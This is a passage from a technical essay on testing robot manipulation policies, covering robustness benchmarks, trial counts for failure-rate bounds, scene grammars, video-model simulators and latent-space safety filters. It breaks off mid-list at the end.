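A high success rate for one factor can also be misleading. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of variants in the part of LIBERO called Object, but in only 53.2% in the part called Goal. The tasks in Goal share one scene, so only the instruction tells them apart. Elsewhere, a policy may be able to work out the task from the scene alone. Ai and colleagues also describe how a model that has always seen a robot do the same thing in a given scene will often ignore the instruction.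 The 99.0% could mean that the policy handles new wording or that it hardly uses the instruction at all. A tester can check which by keeping the scene and asking for a different task.

The seven factors omit the shape of the objects, which mattered so much in the tests by Goel and colleagues, as well as weight and hidden contents. And because each variant belongs to a single factor, the test doesn't systematically cover combinations. An unfamiliar kitchen has a new layout, background and lighting, and an owner who phrases things differently, all at once. If the effects were independent, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under these four changes would be about

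0.742 × 0.933 × 0.887 × 0.795 ≈ 49%.

The true rate could be higher, if the same few tasks fail under every change, or lower, if the changes make each other worse.

### Object-centred, dense and global features

We would like to know which kind of description holds up best under such changes: dense, object-centred (such as keypoints), or *global*, which summarises the whole image in one vector. We can't tell from LIBERO-Plus, because the policies it ranks also differ in their training data and in how they encode actions.

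Smaller experiments by Singh and colleagues, with keypoints, and by Tang and colleagues, with task maps, both favour selecting what matters. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* supports a similar conclusion. It attributes the difference in robustness between its policies to how the vision-language model's output reaches the part that chooses the actions, rather than to the model itself. If so, good features are of limited use when the policy can also pick up accidental details of the training scenes.

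We can partly predict the effect of moving the camera. kPAM's keypoints are 3D positions in the room, so if someone moves the camera and recalibrates it, the same mug yields the same keypoints, up to detection errors. Singh and colleagues use positions in the image, which all shift with the camera, as does a dense map. Dense descriptors can learn to recognise a point from another angle, but the policy still needs the point's location in space. A global vector has no separate entry for location to correct.

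This advantage depends on correct calibration. If the camera rotates a few degrees and nobody notices, the 3D keypoints will be wrong. At a distance of 1 m, an error of 3° displaces a point by about 5 cm, more than the 4 cm tolerance in Gao's test.

### How many trials a claim needs

Real trials avoid the simplifications of a simulator, but the people running them can influence the results. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, addresses this with blind, randomised trials, alongside tests in simulation. The team compared large behaviour models, which are policies trained on many tasks at once, with policies trained on a single task.

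In a blind trial, the person running the robot doesn't know which policy is active, so they can't favour one by placing the mug more conveniently. Testing the policies in random order keeps changes during the day, such as fading light or a worn gripper, from consistently favouring one policy. Under these conditions, training on many tasks made the policies more successful and more robust, and let them learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data.

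Such precautions remove bias, but the results still vary by chance. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. With 50 trials each, the measured difference has a standard error of 7 points, so the worse policy will quite often look as good as the better one. A team needs about 200 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

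Showing that a robot rarely fails takes far more. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The upper bound is therefore

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
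| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even after 50 perfect trials, a robot could still be dropping something once every 17 or 18 attempts. Many of π0.5's tasks take two to five minutes. At that length, the 30,000 trials without a failure needed to bound the failure rate at 10⁻⁴ would take 1,000 to 2,500 hours, not counting the time people need to put the dishes back. If the robot fails once, the same bound requires about 47,000 trials.

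### Why the bound stays with the sampled kitchens

The formula assumes that every trial is an independent draw from one distribution D of situations, and it bounds the failure rate only under D. Repeated trials in one kitchen are draws from that kitchen, so we would learn almost nothing from 30,000 of them about the failure rate in the house next door.

As with kPAM's mugs, a claim about homes requires counting homes, not trials. If a robot works in all three homes of a random sample, the formula with n = 3 gives an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate across homes, so it could still fail in most of them. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1% of homes would take 299 homes without a failure. π0.5's results in three homes show that it can work in an unfamiliar home, but not how often it would.

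A bound for D sometimes carries over to another distribution D′. Let k be a number such that no situation is more than k times as probable under D′ as under D. Then

P(fail under D′) ≤ k × P(fail under D),

because each failing situation contributes at most k times as much as before. Suppose that 10% of the test drawers have recessed handles, compared with 30% in customers' homes, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. Then k is 3, and the 5.8% bound from 50 clean trials becomes 17.4%. If the tests included no recessed handles at all, no finite k exists, and the bound doesn't transfer.

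Calculating k requires the probability of each relevant situation in both places. For the drawer handles, someone had to think of handles as a variable and count them. This variable is now easy to name because Black and colleagues found that unfamiliar handles were among the problems that persisted in some environments. A policy that acts from images can still fail because of kitchen features that nobody has named, and a tester can't count those features.

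### What safety rules require makers to specify

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires makers to assess a machine's risks within stated limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots first published in 2014, also starts from a risk assessment and covers harm from wrong autonomous decisions. Makers must therefore describe the environment, but they can do so in words such as "domestic kitchens". Neither text supplies a prior distribution over kitchens from which to draw trials.

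A maker can reduce the problem by narrowing the intended use, for example by restricting the robot to uncluttered worktops with no knives and no children nearby. But the robot or its owner has to recognise when these conditions don't hold, and the robot can do this only if it can detect knives and children. Limits on the arm's speed and motor torque are easier to verify because they concern x_robot. They can make a collision with a person less harmful, but they don't prevent the robot from slowly pouring water into a toaster.

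## Test kitchens built by rule or by a learned video model

A developer who can't test a robot in hundreds of homes can test it in computer-generated kitchens instead. The older way to make them is to write rules that place dishes and furniture in a physics simulator. A newer way is to have a trained video model predict what the robot's cameras would record.

### Nightly tests of a dish-loading robot

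*TRI tackles manipulation research for reliable, robust human-assist robots* (Tedrake, 2019) describes a Toyota Research Institute (TRI) robot that moved dishes from a sink into a dishwasher. It used a factory arm with a two-finger gripper and cameras around the sink. Its software recognised mugs, plates and silverware, and the robot put everything else into a discard bin as clutter. If someone pushed a dishwasher drawer shut at the wrong moment, the robot set the dish on the counter and opened the drawer again. It could run for hours without interruption.

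The team did nearly all its development in simulation. Each test started from a scenario file, described in Tedrake's lecture slides *Deployable Robotics (Part II)*. The file gives every parameter, starting condition and source of noise either an exact value or a probability distribution, and it states the success criteria as constraints. To test picking a single mug out of the sink, the program placed the mug at random, varied its material and the lighting, and generated its shape, anywhere from a small espresso cup to a wide coffee mug. The tests ran overnight, and the team received a report of new failures every morning.

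The first bugs were in the simulator, which produced events that could never happen in reality. Later ones were in the robot's software. The motion planning was too sensitive to the dishwasher rack's starting position, so the engineers switched to a different scheme. In a subtler case, the robot judged it could place a mug, began to load it and stopped because the rack appeared closed. The team added calibrated noise to the rack perception, presumably so the simulation would produce such misreadings about as often as the real cameras did.

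The engineers could check each fix against the scenario that had prompted it and all earlier ones. They then made the tests more varied and repeated the process until the simulated job was harder than the real one. Plain random sampling was enough to find failures at that stage, but Tedrake also wrote that failures were getting rarer and subtler, and that finding them efficiently was becoming the core research problem.

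He doesn't say how many scenarios or failures there were, so we can't calculate this robot's failure rate. For a sense of scale, a later TRI comparison of learned policies used 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, according to Epoch AI. A perfect score on the stored scenarios wouldn't give us the failure rate either, because the engineers had changed the robot until it passed them. An unbiased estimate requires new random scenarios and no changes to the robot during the test.

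### The generator's parameters as the environment state

A scenario file is a form of x_world. It lists the variables that describe the sink and gives each a prior distribution. The test covers only those variables.

At first, for example, the dishwasher racks that the robot wasn't using always started at position zero, so no number of runs could have revealed a failure that occurs only when one of those racks is half open. The team later randomized the starting positions of these racks too, which added variables to x_world and meant the test could reveal such failures.

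Someone has to think of each variable before a rule-based generator can vary it. Tedrake imagines a child who paints "#1 DAD!" on a mug, and a robot that fails to recognise the mug and throws it away. A generator that varies only height, width and material will never produce this mug.

### Scene grammars

A random script can produce very varied kitchens, but the probability of any one of them is usually hard to work out afterwards. A *scene grammar* makes that calculation possible because it generates each scene through rules with stated probabilities. *Scene Grammars, Factor Graphs, and Belief Propagation* (Chua and Felzenszwalb, 2016) defines such a grammar as a set of possible scenes together with a probability distribution over them. A tester needs both, the set as the input domain and the distribution as the prior.

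As a small invented example, take a table with a north and a south side and two rules:

- each side of the table has a place setting with probability 0.5;
- a setting always has a plate, and has a cup with probability 0.6.

The rules allow six combinations of dishes.

| On the table | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| One plate | 0.20 |
| One plate, one cup | 0.30 |
| Two plates | 0.04 |
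| Two plates, one cup | 0.12 |
| Two plates, two cups | 0.09 |

The grammar also needs positions. It gives each object a random pose relative to its group, so the cup might stand 15 cm to the right of the setting's centre, give or take 2 cm. If the setting moves, its plate and cup move with it. The probability density of a whole scene is then

p(scene) = (product of the probabilities of each group's contents) × (product of the densities of each relative pose).

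For a single setting on the north side with a cup, the first product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, where the second 0.5 is the chance that the south side is empty. The number of objects can vary between scenes, which a fixed-length state vector doesn't allow.

In *Generative Modeling of Environments with Scene Grammars and Variational Inference*, Izatt and Tedrake use a grammar to describe a table for four. Any combination of the four place settings can be present, so the grammar stores 2⁴ = 16 probabilities, one for each combination. Each setting can have any combination of eight items (a plate, a cup, and a fork, knife or spoon on either side), which requires 2⁸ = 256 probabilities. Because each combination has its own probability, the grammar can record that a fork on the left usually comes with a knife on the right.

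These rules can still put two plates in the same place. Izatt and Tedrake shift the objects to the nearest arrangement without overlaps, and for 3D scenes they run a short physics simulation so that everything comes to rest. This step slightly changes the distribution, so the calculated density no longer exactly matches that of the finished scene.

The probabilities can be fitted to observed scenes instead of guessed. An observed scene lists objects but not their groups, so the program first has to infer which group each object belongs to, such as whether a cup near the corner is part of the north or the east place setting. It then adjusts the probabilities to make the observed scenes more likely. In one experiment, people arranged one to six mugs on simulated shelves 100 times. After fitting, the grammar mostly placed mugs upright or upside down, as the people had.

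A fitted grammar can also flag unusual scenes. Izatt and Tedrake trained one on tables that never had a spoon to the left of the plate. When a spoon appeared there, that place setting scored abnormally low. A robot could use this score to detect a kitchen unlike the ones in its tests, and an engineer could see which part of the scene lowered the score.

However, someone has to write the rules by hand, and every object must be a rigid item of a known class. The method also did badly on a cluttered bin of dishes, a scene close to what the dish-loading robot faced. The program couldn't reliably find the centres of the piles, so it couldn't tell which dishes belonged together. Izatt (2022), in *Capturing Distributions over Worlds for Robotics with Spatial Scene Grammars*, developed better ways to assign objects to groups, but still called describing this distribution "an open and difficult problem".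 According to Izatt's web page on the thesis, one obstacle is that the fitting assumes a full list of objects, while the available data are images.

### Forty-four million scenes from one grammar

In *Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search*, Pfaff, Dai and colleagues (2025) used Izatt's grammars to produce over 44 million scenes with up to 125 objects each. The scenes are of five types, including breakfast tables, pantry shelves and a restaurant. They then trained a generative network on these scenes. The network outputs a list of objects from a fixed library, each with a pose in SE(3). One library entry means "no object", so the number of objects can vary. Software then removes overlaps between the objects and lets them settle in a simulator.

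Unlike the grammar, the network lets a tester steer it towards difficult scenes. After training with a reward for the number of objects, it filled a shelf with more items than the training data's maximum of 23. A search that repeatedly regenerated unstable or missing objects placed 34 stable objects on a dim sum table, compared with an average of 17 in the training data. The network also follows written requests, such as one for a scene with an avocado and five apples.

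To measure realism, Pfaff and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the network's scenes from the training scenes. It was right 53% of the time for living-room shelves, barely better than guessing, and 71% for the cluttered restaurant. But the training scenes came from a grammar, so a score near 50% shows only that the network's scenes look like the grammar's, which may differ from real homes. Pfaff and colleagues acknowledge that procedural data may miss some of the variety of real environments. Steering also changes how often each kind of scene appears, so although a failure on an overfull shelf is useful to an engineer, we can't use steered scenes to estimate how often the robot fails on ordinary shelves.

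In *SpatialGrammar* (2026), a language model lays out a room on a grid seen from above, using a small formal language, and a compiler converts the layout into 3D. The model can specify an object by description, such as a vintage globe, and the software retrieves a matching 3D model from an outside collection. This removes the fixed library, but the prior then reflects what the language model tends to write, which may differ from how people furnish their homes. The grid also suits furniture better than small items. Pfaff and colleagues point out that forks standing in a utensil jar need full 3D rotations.

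### The sandbox hypothesis

If Tedrake's sandbox hypothesis is right, the simulated kitchens only have to be rich enough for a first deployment. They don't have to include every possible kitchen, because the whole fleet keeps improving afterwards by learning from each robot's mistakes, such as mishandling a mug.

The strongest evidence for the sandbox comes from walking robots. In a podcast interview, Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026), Tedrake said that training in simulation on stairs, bumps and "a handful of different things" is enough for a robot to walk over almost anything. He called this a huge result that nobody had expected to be so easy, and said theory is still far from explaining such successes. If the result carried over to kitchens, a test generator could omit many variables without much harm.

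What works for walking robots may not carry over to kitchen robots. A walking robot mostly needs the ground to hold its weight, whereas a kitchen robot must change particular objects in particular ways. Tedrake himself said that manipulation has a somewhat different data problem. He suggested taking video and multimodal models that already contain knowledge of the world and training them to output actions. π0.5 follows this approach and did better with more training homes, but its training environments were largely real rooms. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a company post, likewise says that a policy that could already fold laundry and rearrange packages needed only new data to learn to load a dishwasher.

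Fleet learning has less evidence behind it, since in 2026 Tedrake still described real-world deployment as the field's next major milestone. But a fleet could find rare failures faster than any laboratory. If a thousand robots each did 20 tasks a day, then about every 50 days they would encounter a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. These failures would happen in people's kitchens, though, which may be acceptable for a chipped plate but not for a burn. Developers therefore still have to use the sandbox to rule out the worst failures before deployment.

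In his slides, Tedrake connects his doubt about simulating napkins, ketchup and soba noodles to the question of how accurate a model has to be. He weighs the model's accuracy and the robot's control over its surroundings against the demands of the task. A crude model of ketchup may be enough for a robot that wipes it up, because the robot can look again and wipe again. Squeezing a neat line of ketchup onto a plate would need a much more accurate model.

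### A video model in place of the simulator

A video model doesn't need equations for how ketchup flows, because it learns from recordings how things move. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can replace a rule-based simulator. They further trained Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, on recordings of a two-armed robot.

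1. The policy receives images from four cameras and an instruction, and outputs the next movements.
2. The video model receives the same images and the planned robot poses, and generates what all four cameras would record.
3. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements. This repeats until the episode is eight seconds long.
4. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

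The researchers create a new situation by describing a change in words, such as swapping the banana for a pink brush. An image editor makes the change in the overhead view, and another version of Veo generates the other three views. Majumdar and colleagues' earlier method also edited images but made its prediction from the first frame alone, whereas here the policy acts through the whole episode.

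The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The predictions accurately ranked eight versions of a policy on five tasks and correlated strongly with the real success rates, but the predicted rates were too low.

They then altered the scenes in four ways and rebuilt them with real objects. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that an extra soft toy on the table, small or large, would do the least harm, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to manipulate the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. The *mean maximum rank violation* was 0.06. This measure finds, for each condition, the largest difference in real success between it and any condition that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences. A perfect ranking scores 0.

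The rank violation and the correlation can both look good when the predictions are far off. Suppose three conditions have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the model predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The model reverses the order of the last two, whose real rates differ by 10 points, so the rank violation is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.07. The correlation is 0.84. Yet every prediction is 15 to 30 points too low. With only four kinds of change, a correlation would also have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The agreement is encouraging and supports using the model to choose between policies, but not to certify one.

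The team also compared five versions of the policy under each kind of change. The predictions worked best for new backgrounds and extra toys. With unfamiliar objects, all the versions did so badly that they were hard to rank.

Some of the videos contain visible errors. In one, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Contact with small objects is a general weakness. The episodes are also short compared with household tasks, which take several minutes, and keeping four camera views consistent for even one minute remains unsolved. Choromanski and colleagues note that liquids and deformable objects are hard for physics simulators, but they compared their model with reality on pick-and-place tasks, so we don't know whether it would simulate noodles accurately.

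### Hands, scissors and false alarms

The video model is most useful for dangerous scenes that would be hard to build in a simulator or unsafe to stage. Choromanski and colleagues used it to generate hazardous scenes in which the robot needs both the image and the instruction to act safely. When told to grab a red block quickly, the policy moved the gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

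These examples don't show how often the model's predicted failures are real. The predicted success rates suggest that false alarms may be common. If a policy succeeds in 80% of real scenes and the video model predicts 60%, then 40% of the simulated runs fail but only 20% of the real ones do, so at least half of the predicted failures would not happen in reality. The model can also miss failures, for example by showing a firm grip on a mug that would have slipped.

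A simulator built by rule also produces false alarms, as TRI's team found, but they are easier to track down. The engineer can replay the scenario exactly, move the mug by 1 cm, change its friction and read off the contact forces. If two objects overlapped at the start and flew apart, their positions show it. With a generated video, the engineer can't look up the mug's weight. They can ask the image editor for a smaller handle but can't set it to 2 cm, and they have to judge from the pictures whether the policy or the video model made the mistake.

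Video models have the advantage in visual realism. Choromanski and colleagues write that making a physics simulator look like the real camera images can take months of expert work. A video model starts with realistic images and can add a hand or a soft toy without anyone building a 3D model of it. But realistic images don't guarantee realistic forces, which determine whether a plate slips.

Testers can use the video model to find failures and the rules to measure them. Once they have confirmed the laptop accident with real props, an engineer can add scissors to the scene grammar and vary their position over thousands of runs. The engineer still needs data on how often people leave scissors on an open laptop to turn the results into a failure rate.

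## Guarantees computed on a learned state

The pendulum proof used an angle and a speed, which an engineer can name and measure. The numbers in a learned latent state have no such names, but we can still predict how they change and show that some function of them stays above a limit. Such a result holds for the learned model, and it protects a real mug only if the model's predictions stay close enough to what happens in the kitchen.

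### A state estimate from raw pixels

An easier problem is to keep a state with named variables and compute it directly from the pixels. Lee, Schoedel and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Torques with Linear Feedback*, balanced a pole on a moving cart with only a camera that faced the cart. The state x has four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the two velocities. Near the upright position, a linear model describes the motion well:

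x_next = Ax + Bu.

Here u is the motor command, and A and B are fixed matrices. A linear controller sets u = −Kx, which moves the cart under the pole when the pole leans. Since the robot doesn't know x, it uses an estimate x̂ and updates it with every image:

x̂_next = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − ŷ).

This is a *Luenberger observer*. The first two terms predict the next state. The last term corrects the prediction by comparing the new image y, a list of pixel values, with the expected image ŷ. The gain matrix L determines how much each pixel's difference changes each variable. A simpler example is a single sensor that measures the cart's position. With a prediction of 11 cm, a reading of 13 cm and a gain of 0.5, the new estimate would be 12 cm. The observer also carries over information from earlier images, which it needs because one image doesn't show velocity.

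Computing ŷ would normally take a program that renders the scene. Lee and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the image depends linearly on the state, so that ŷ = C(Ax̂ + Bu). Collecting the terms gives

x̂_next = A_L x̂ + B_L u + Ly + d,

where A_L = (I − LC)A, B_L = (I − LC)B and d is a constant offset. A "teacher" controller, which gets its state from sensors on the cart and pole, provides the training data. Least squares then finds the matrices that best reproduce the teacher's next estimate from its current estimate, its command and the new image.

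On the real cart, each image had 115 × 140 = 16,100 pixels, so L had 64,400 entries. The 20 demonstrations contained only about 3,000 images, and many different matrices would fit them perfectly. Lee and colleagues therefore penalised large entries in L, which pushes most entries towards zero. In simulation, the pixels around the cart mattered most, and for the pole's angle, so did those at its tip.

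With 40 simulated demonstrations, the policy balanced the pole from 97 of 100 starting states. With 80, it balanced the pole from all 100. On hardware, 50 seconds of demonstrations were enough for a policy that recovered from pushes and kept the pole upright while something blocked part of the view. Lee and colleagues don't give a success rate for the hardware tests.

### What the stability constraint guarantees

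If we substitute u = −Kx̂ into the observer, it becomes

x̂_next = Mx̂ + Ly + d, with M = (I − LC)(A − BK).

Lee and colleagues constrain the least-squares problem so that M must shorten every vector it multiplies. The problem remains convex, so a solver can find the best observer that meets the constraint. They call the constraint equivalent to the textbook condition that all eigenvalues of M have magnitude below 1, but it is stricter. It also excludes matrices that lengthen a vector at first but shrink it to zero over many steps.

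They also write that the constraint keeps the estimation error from diverging, but this doesn't follow. Subtracting the observer's equation from the true dynamics gives

x_next − x̂_next = (I − LC)A(x − x̂),

so the error depends on A_L, not M. Take a system with one variable, where A = 1.1, B = 1, K = 0.6 and L = 0. Then M = 0.5, which satisfies the constraint. But with L = 0 the observer ignores the camera. If the estimate starts at 0 and the true state at 1, the controller does nothing and the error grows by 10% per step. The constraint guarantees only that the estimate stays bounded as long as the pixel values do. An engineer who wants the error to shrink could constrain A_L instead, since it is one of the matrices in the original least-squares problem.

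Even this proof would assume that images vary linearly with the state. If we average a photograph of the cart on the left with one of the cart on the right, we get two faint carts instead of one in the middle, so the assumption is inaccurate for large movements. The hardware results suggest that feedback made up for this inaccuracy on this system, but the proof doesn't account for it.

The method also needs a known system, because the teacher must already have a state, and nobody can supply one for a chopped onion. It needs a fixed view because each entry of L belongs to one pixel. If the camera turns and the image shifts by ten pixels, the gains for the tip of the pole apply to the background. Lee and colleagues list both limitations. They also used a white pole against a black background and covered reflective parts with black cloth.

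### A safety value for states without names

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses no named variables. Its *latent safety filter* checks each action that a policy or a human operator proposes, and replaces the action if it would lead to danger. The filter relies on a *world model*, in which an encoder turns camera images and joint readings into a latent state z, and a transition model predicts the next z from the current one and an action. The filter can use the predicted z directly, whereas the video models used for testing generate images for a policy to act on.

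To define failure, people label recorded images as safe or failed. A small network then learns a *margin* l(z), which should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. Training minimises

average of max(0, δ − l(z)) over the safe images + average of max(0, δ + l(z)) over the failures.

With δ = 1, a safe image with a margin of 0.4 adds 0.6 to its average, and a failure with a margin of −1.2 adds nothing. People only need to recognise a spill in a picture, not describe it in coordinates.

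The margin detects a failure only once it has happened. To look ahead, the filter uses a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min{l(z), max over actions of V(next z)}.

V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it always takes the best available action from now on. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does.

Suppose a robot is pulling a mug out of a crowded cupboard and the model has only three latent states. The descriptions in brackets are for our convenience.

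| State | After a slow pull | After a fast pull | l | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ (mug steady) | z₁ | z₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| z₂ (mug falling) | z₃ | z₃ | 0.5 | −1 |
| z₃ (mug broken) | z₃ | z₃ | −1 | −1 |

To compute V, we start with V = l and apply the recursion until V stops changing. For z₂, both actions lead to z₃, so V = min{0.5, −1} = −1. For z₁, the slow pull is the better action, and V = min{0.8, max(0.8, −1)} = 0.8. A second pass gives the same values.

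Suppose the robot is in z₁, the policy proposes a fast pull and the filter's threshold is 0.3. The model predicts that the fast pull leads to z₂, where V is −1. This is below the threshold, so the robot instead takes the action with the highest V, a slow pull. A filter that checked only the margin l would have allowed the fast pull, because the mug in z₂ is falling but still whole, and l(z₂) is 0.5.

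Nakamura and colleagues can't list the states in a table, since the latent state in their hardware experiment has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers. They train a network to approximate V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions. To make the recursion converge to a single solution, they also discount it:

V(z) = (1 − γ)l(z) + γ min{l(z), max over actions of V(next z)},

with γ below 1. This makes distant failures count for less. If γ is 0.9 and every state before the failure has a margin of 0.5, then a state from which failure is certain still gets a positive V when the failure is more than ten steps away. A γ closer to 1 or a higher threshold gives an earlier warning.

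### From a simulated car to a bag of Skittles

The team first tested the filter on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle, because the exact V is known for this problem. The filter, which used images, wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states where the exact controller can avoid it. A version that learned from the true state succeeded from 246, so using images reduced performance only slightly here.

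Next, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would have been too strict. Failures fell from 36% to 20% of 50 runs with the filter, which is promising but could be chance. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the margin was negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

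On hardware, a robot had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained one policy to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

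The same filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder treated the bags as similar but the transition model had never learned how a stiff bag moves.

They write that, even with a perfectly computed V, the robot could avoid failure only "in its representation of the world". Their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the margin and V can each be wrong.

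### Heat and rice that the camera can't see

A latent state may also lack the information that safety depends on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax went above 72°C. A filter with an ordinary colour camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera always lifted it.

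A simple accuracy check could have missed this problem. A classifier using only the colour images labelled 87% of them correctly, but its average accuracy over the safe and unsafe classes was 63%, not far above guessing. Kim and colleagues prefer to measure how much an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label. By this measure, colour images provided 22% of the information needed, while infrared images provided 80%.

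They then trained the world model to predict infrared images from colour images, so the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still couldn't measure the temperature. It lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

In a second task, the robot held an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it was not allowed to spill any. The colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct for this. They recorded 50 spills and chose a threshold that should allow about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. By the usual formula, this threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities. The robot could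 therefore pour only if the model predicted a spill probability below 2%.

With a full bottle, the robot then spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. But with an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter allowed the robot to pour in only 18% of trials. When the model also used a touch sensor, the robot spilled equally often with the full bottle, and the filter allowed 60% of the pours with the empty one. Calibration can therefore limit how often the robot spills, but it doesn't help the robot detect whether the bottle is full, so without the touch sensor the robot has to refuse most of the safe pours.

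### Models that are wrong without warning

A world model can also make bad predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data didn't include a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. When the car drove in, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place.

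Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement u. Where there was little training data, the networks usually disagree more. The filter treats a large disagreement as a failure by replacing the margin with

min{l(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant. If l(z) = 0.6, u = 1.4 and both constants are 1, the new margin is −0.4, so the filter avoids a state that the old margin classed as safe.

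They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Conformal prediction sets ε from calibration recordings that all come from familiar situations. Its guarantee therefore limits how often the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses. Seo and colleagues accordingly claim a statistical guarantee for this component, not for the whole system.

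The networks can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area where a simulated car moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

Their own filter measures the prediction error at each step by comparing the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. It then sets a radius around the next prediction based on recent errors, and uses the lowest V within that radius instead of V at the predicted state. In the slippery area, the error rose, the radius grew and the filter steered away in time.

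Cao and Bansal also tested their filter on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed recorded movements under four filters. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

Cao and Bansal prove a probabilistic bound on the share of steps in which the error exceeds the radius. With their hardware settings, the bound is 45% plus 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, it is about 56%, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. The filter did much better in practice than this weak bound suggests. But the bound doesn't rule out a spill, and Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee. The method also reacts only after an error has appeared, which may be too late if the first error breaks the mug.

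### Margins that connect the model to the kitchen

To make a claim about the real system, we need a bound on the model's error. Suppose that the true next latent state is never further than e from the prediction, and that V changes by at most c per unit of distance. Then

V(true next z) ≥ V(predicted next z) − c × e.

With c = 2 and e = 0.1, the real value can be 0.2 lower than the predicted one, so a threshold of 0.3 on the predicted value keeps the real value at or above 0.1. This covers a single step. Losses can add up over a longer run, so the proof must also show that the robot can make up the loss at each step. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Lutkus and colleagues that a margin proportional to the model's error is enough for one type of safety function.

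A second margin is necessary because several real situations can share one latent state z. Let h measure how safe a real situation is, with negative values for unsafe ones. Suppose tilting an empty bottle has h = 0.9, tilting a full one has h = −0.5, and both give the same z. A certificate for the empty bottle then needs a margin of 0.9 − (−0.5) = 1.4 to cover the full one. The empty bottle's h is only 0.9, so the filter must block both tilts. Better predictions don't reduce this margin. A different encoder may help if the image shows the difference between the bottles. Otherwise, the robot needs another sensor.

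We usually can't calculate these margins, because they depend on the true state. Mootz and colleagues instead use recordings to estimate how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given latent state. They group similar pairs of latent states and actions into cells. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions lie in cells that also contain an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30% of the safe actions to stop every recorded unsafe one. Of the three designs they compared in a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest share of safe actions in such cells, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

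They also prove a bound for the real system. If the robot is in a state from which it can recover, and a backup policy is known to keep it in such states, the probability that it leaves them in the next step is at most δ. The bound requires the unsafe actions used for calibration to be exchangeable with those the robot will meet. A smaller δ requires more of these calibration actions, as with the calibration images for pose sets. At 15 actions per second, a minute has 900 steps, so with δ = 0.001 the bound on the probability of failure within a minute is 90%.

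Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, aim for a guarantee over a whole plan.

1. They measure the world model's errors on held-out recordings and use conformal prediction to find a region that should contain the next error.
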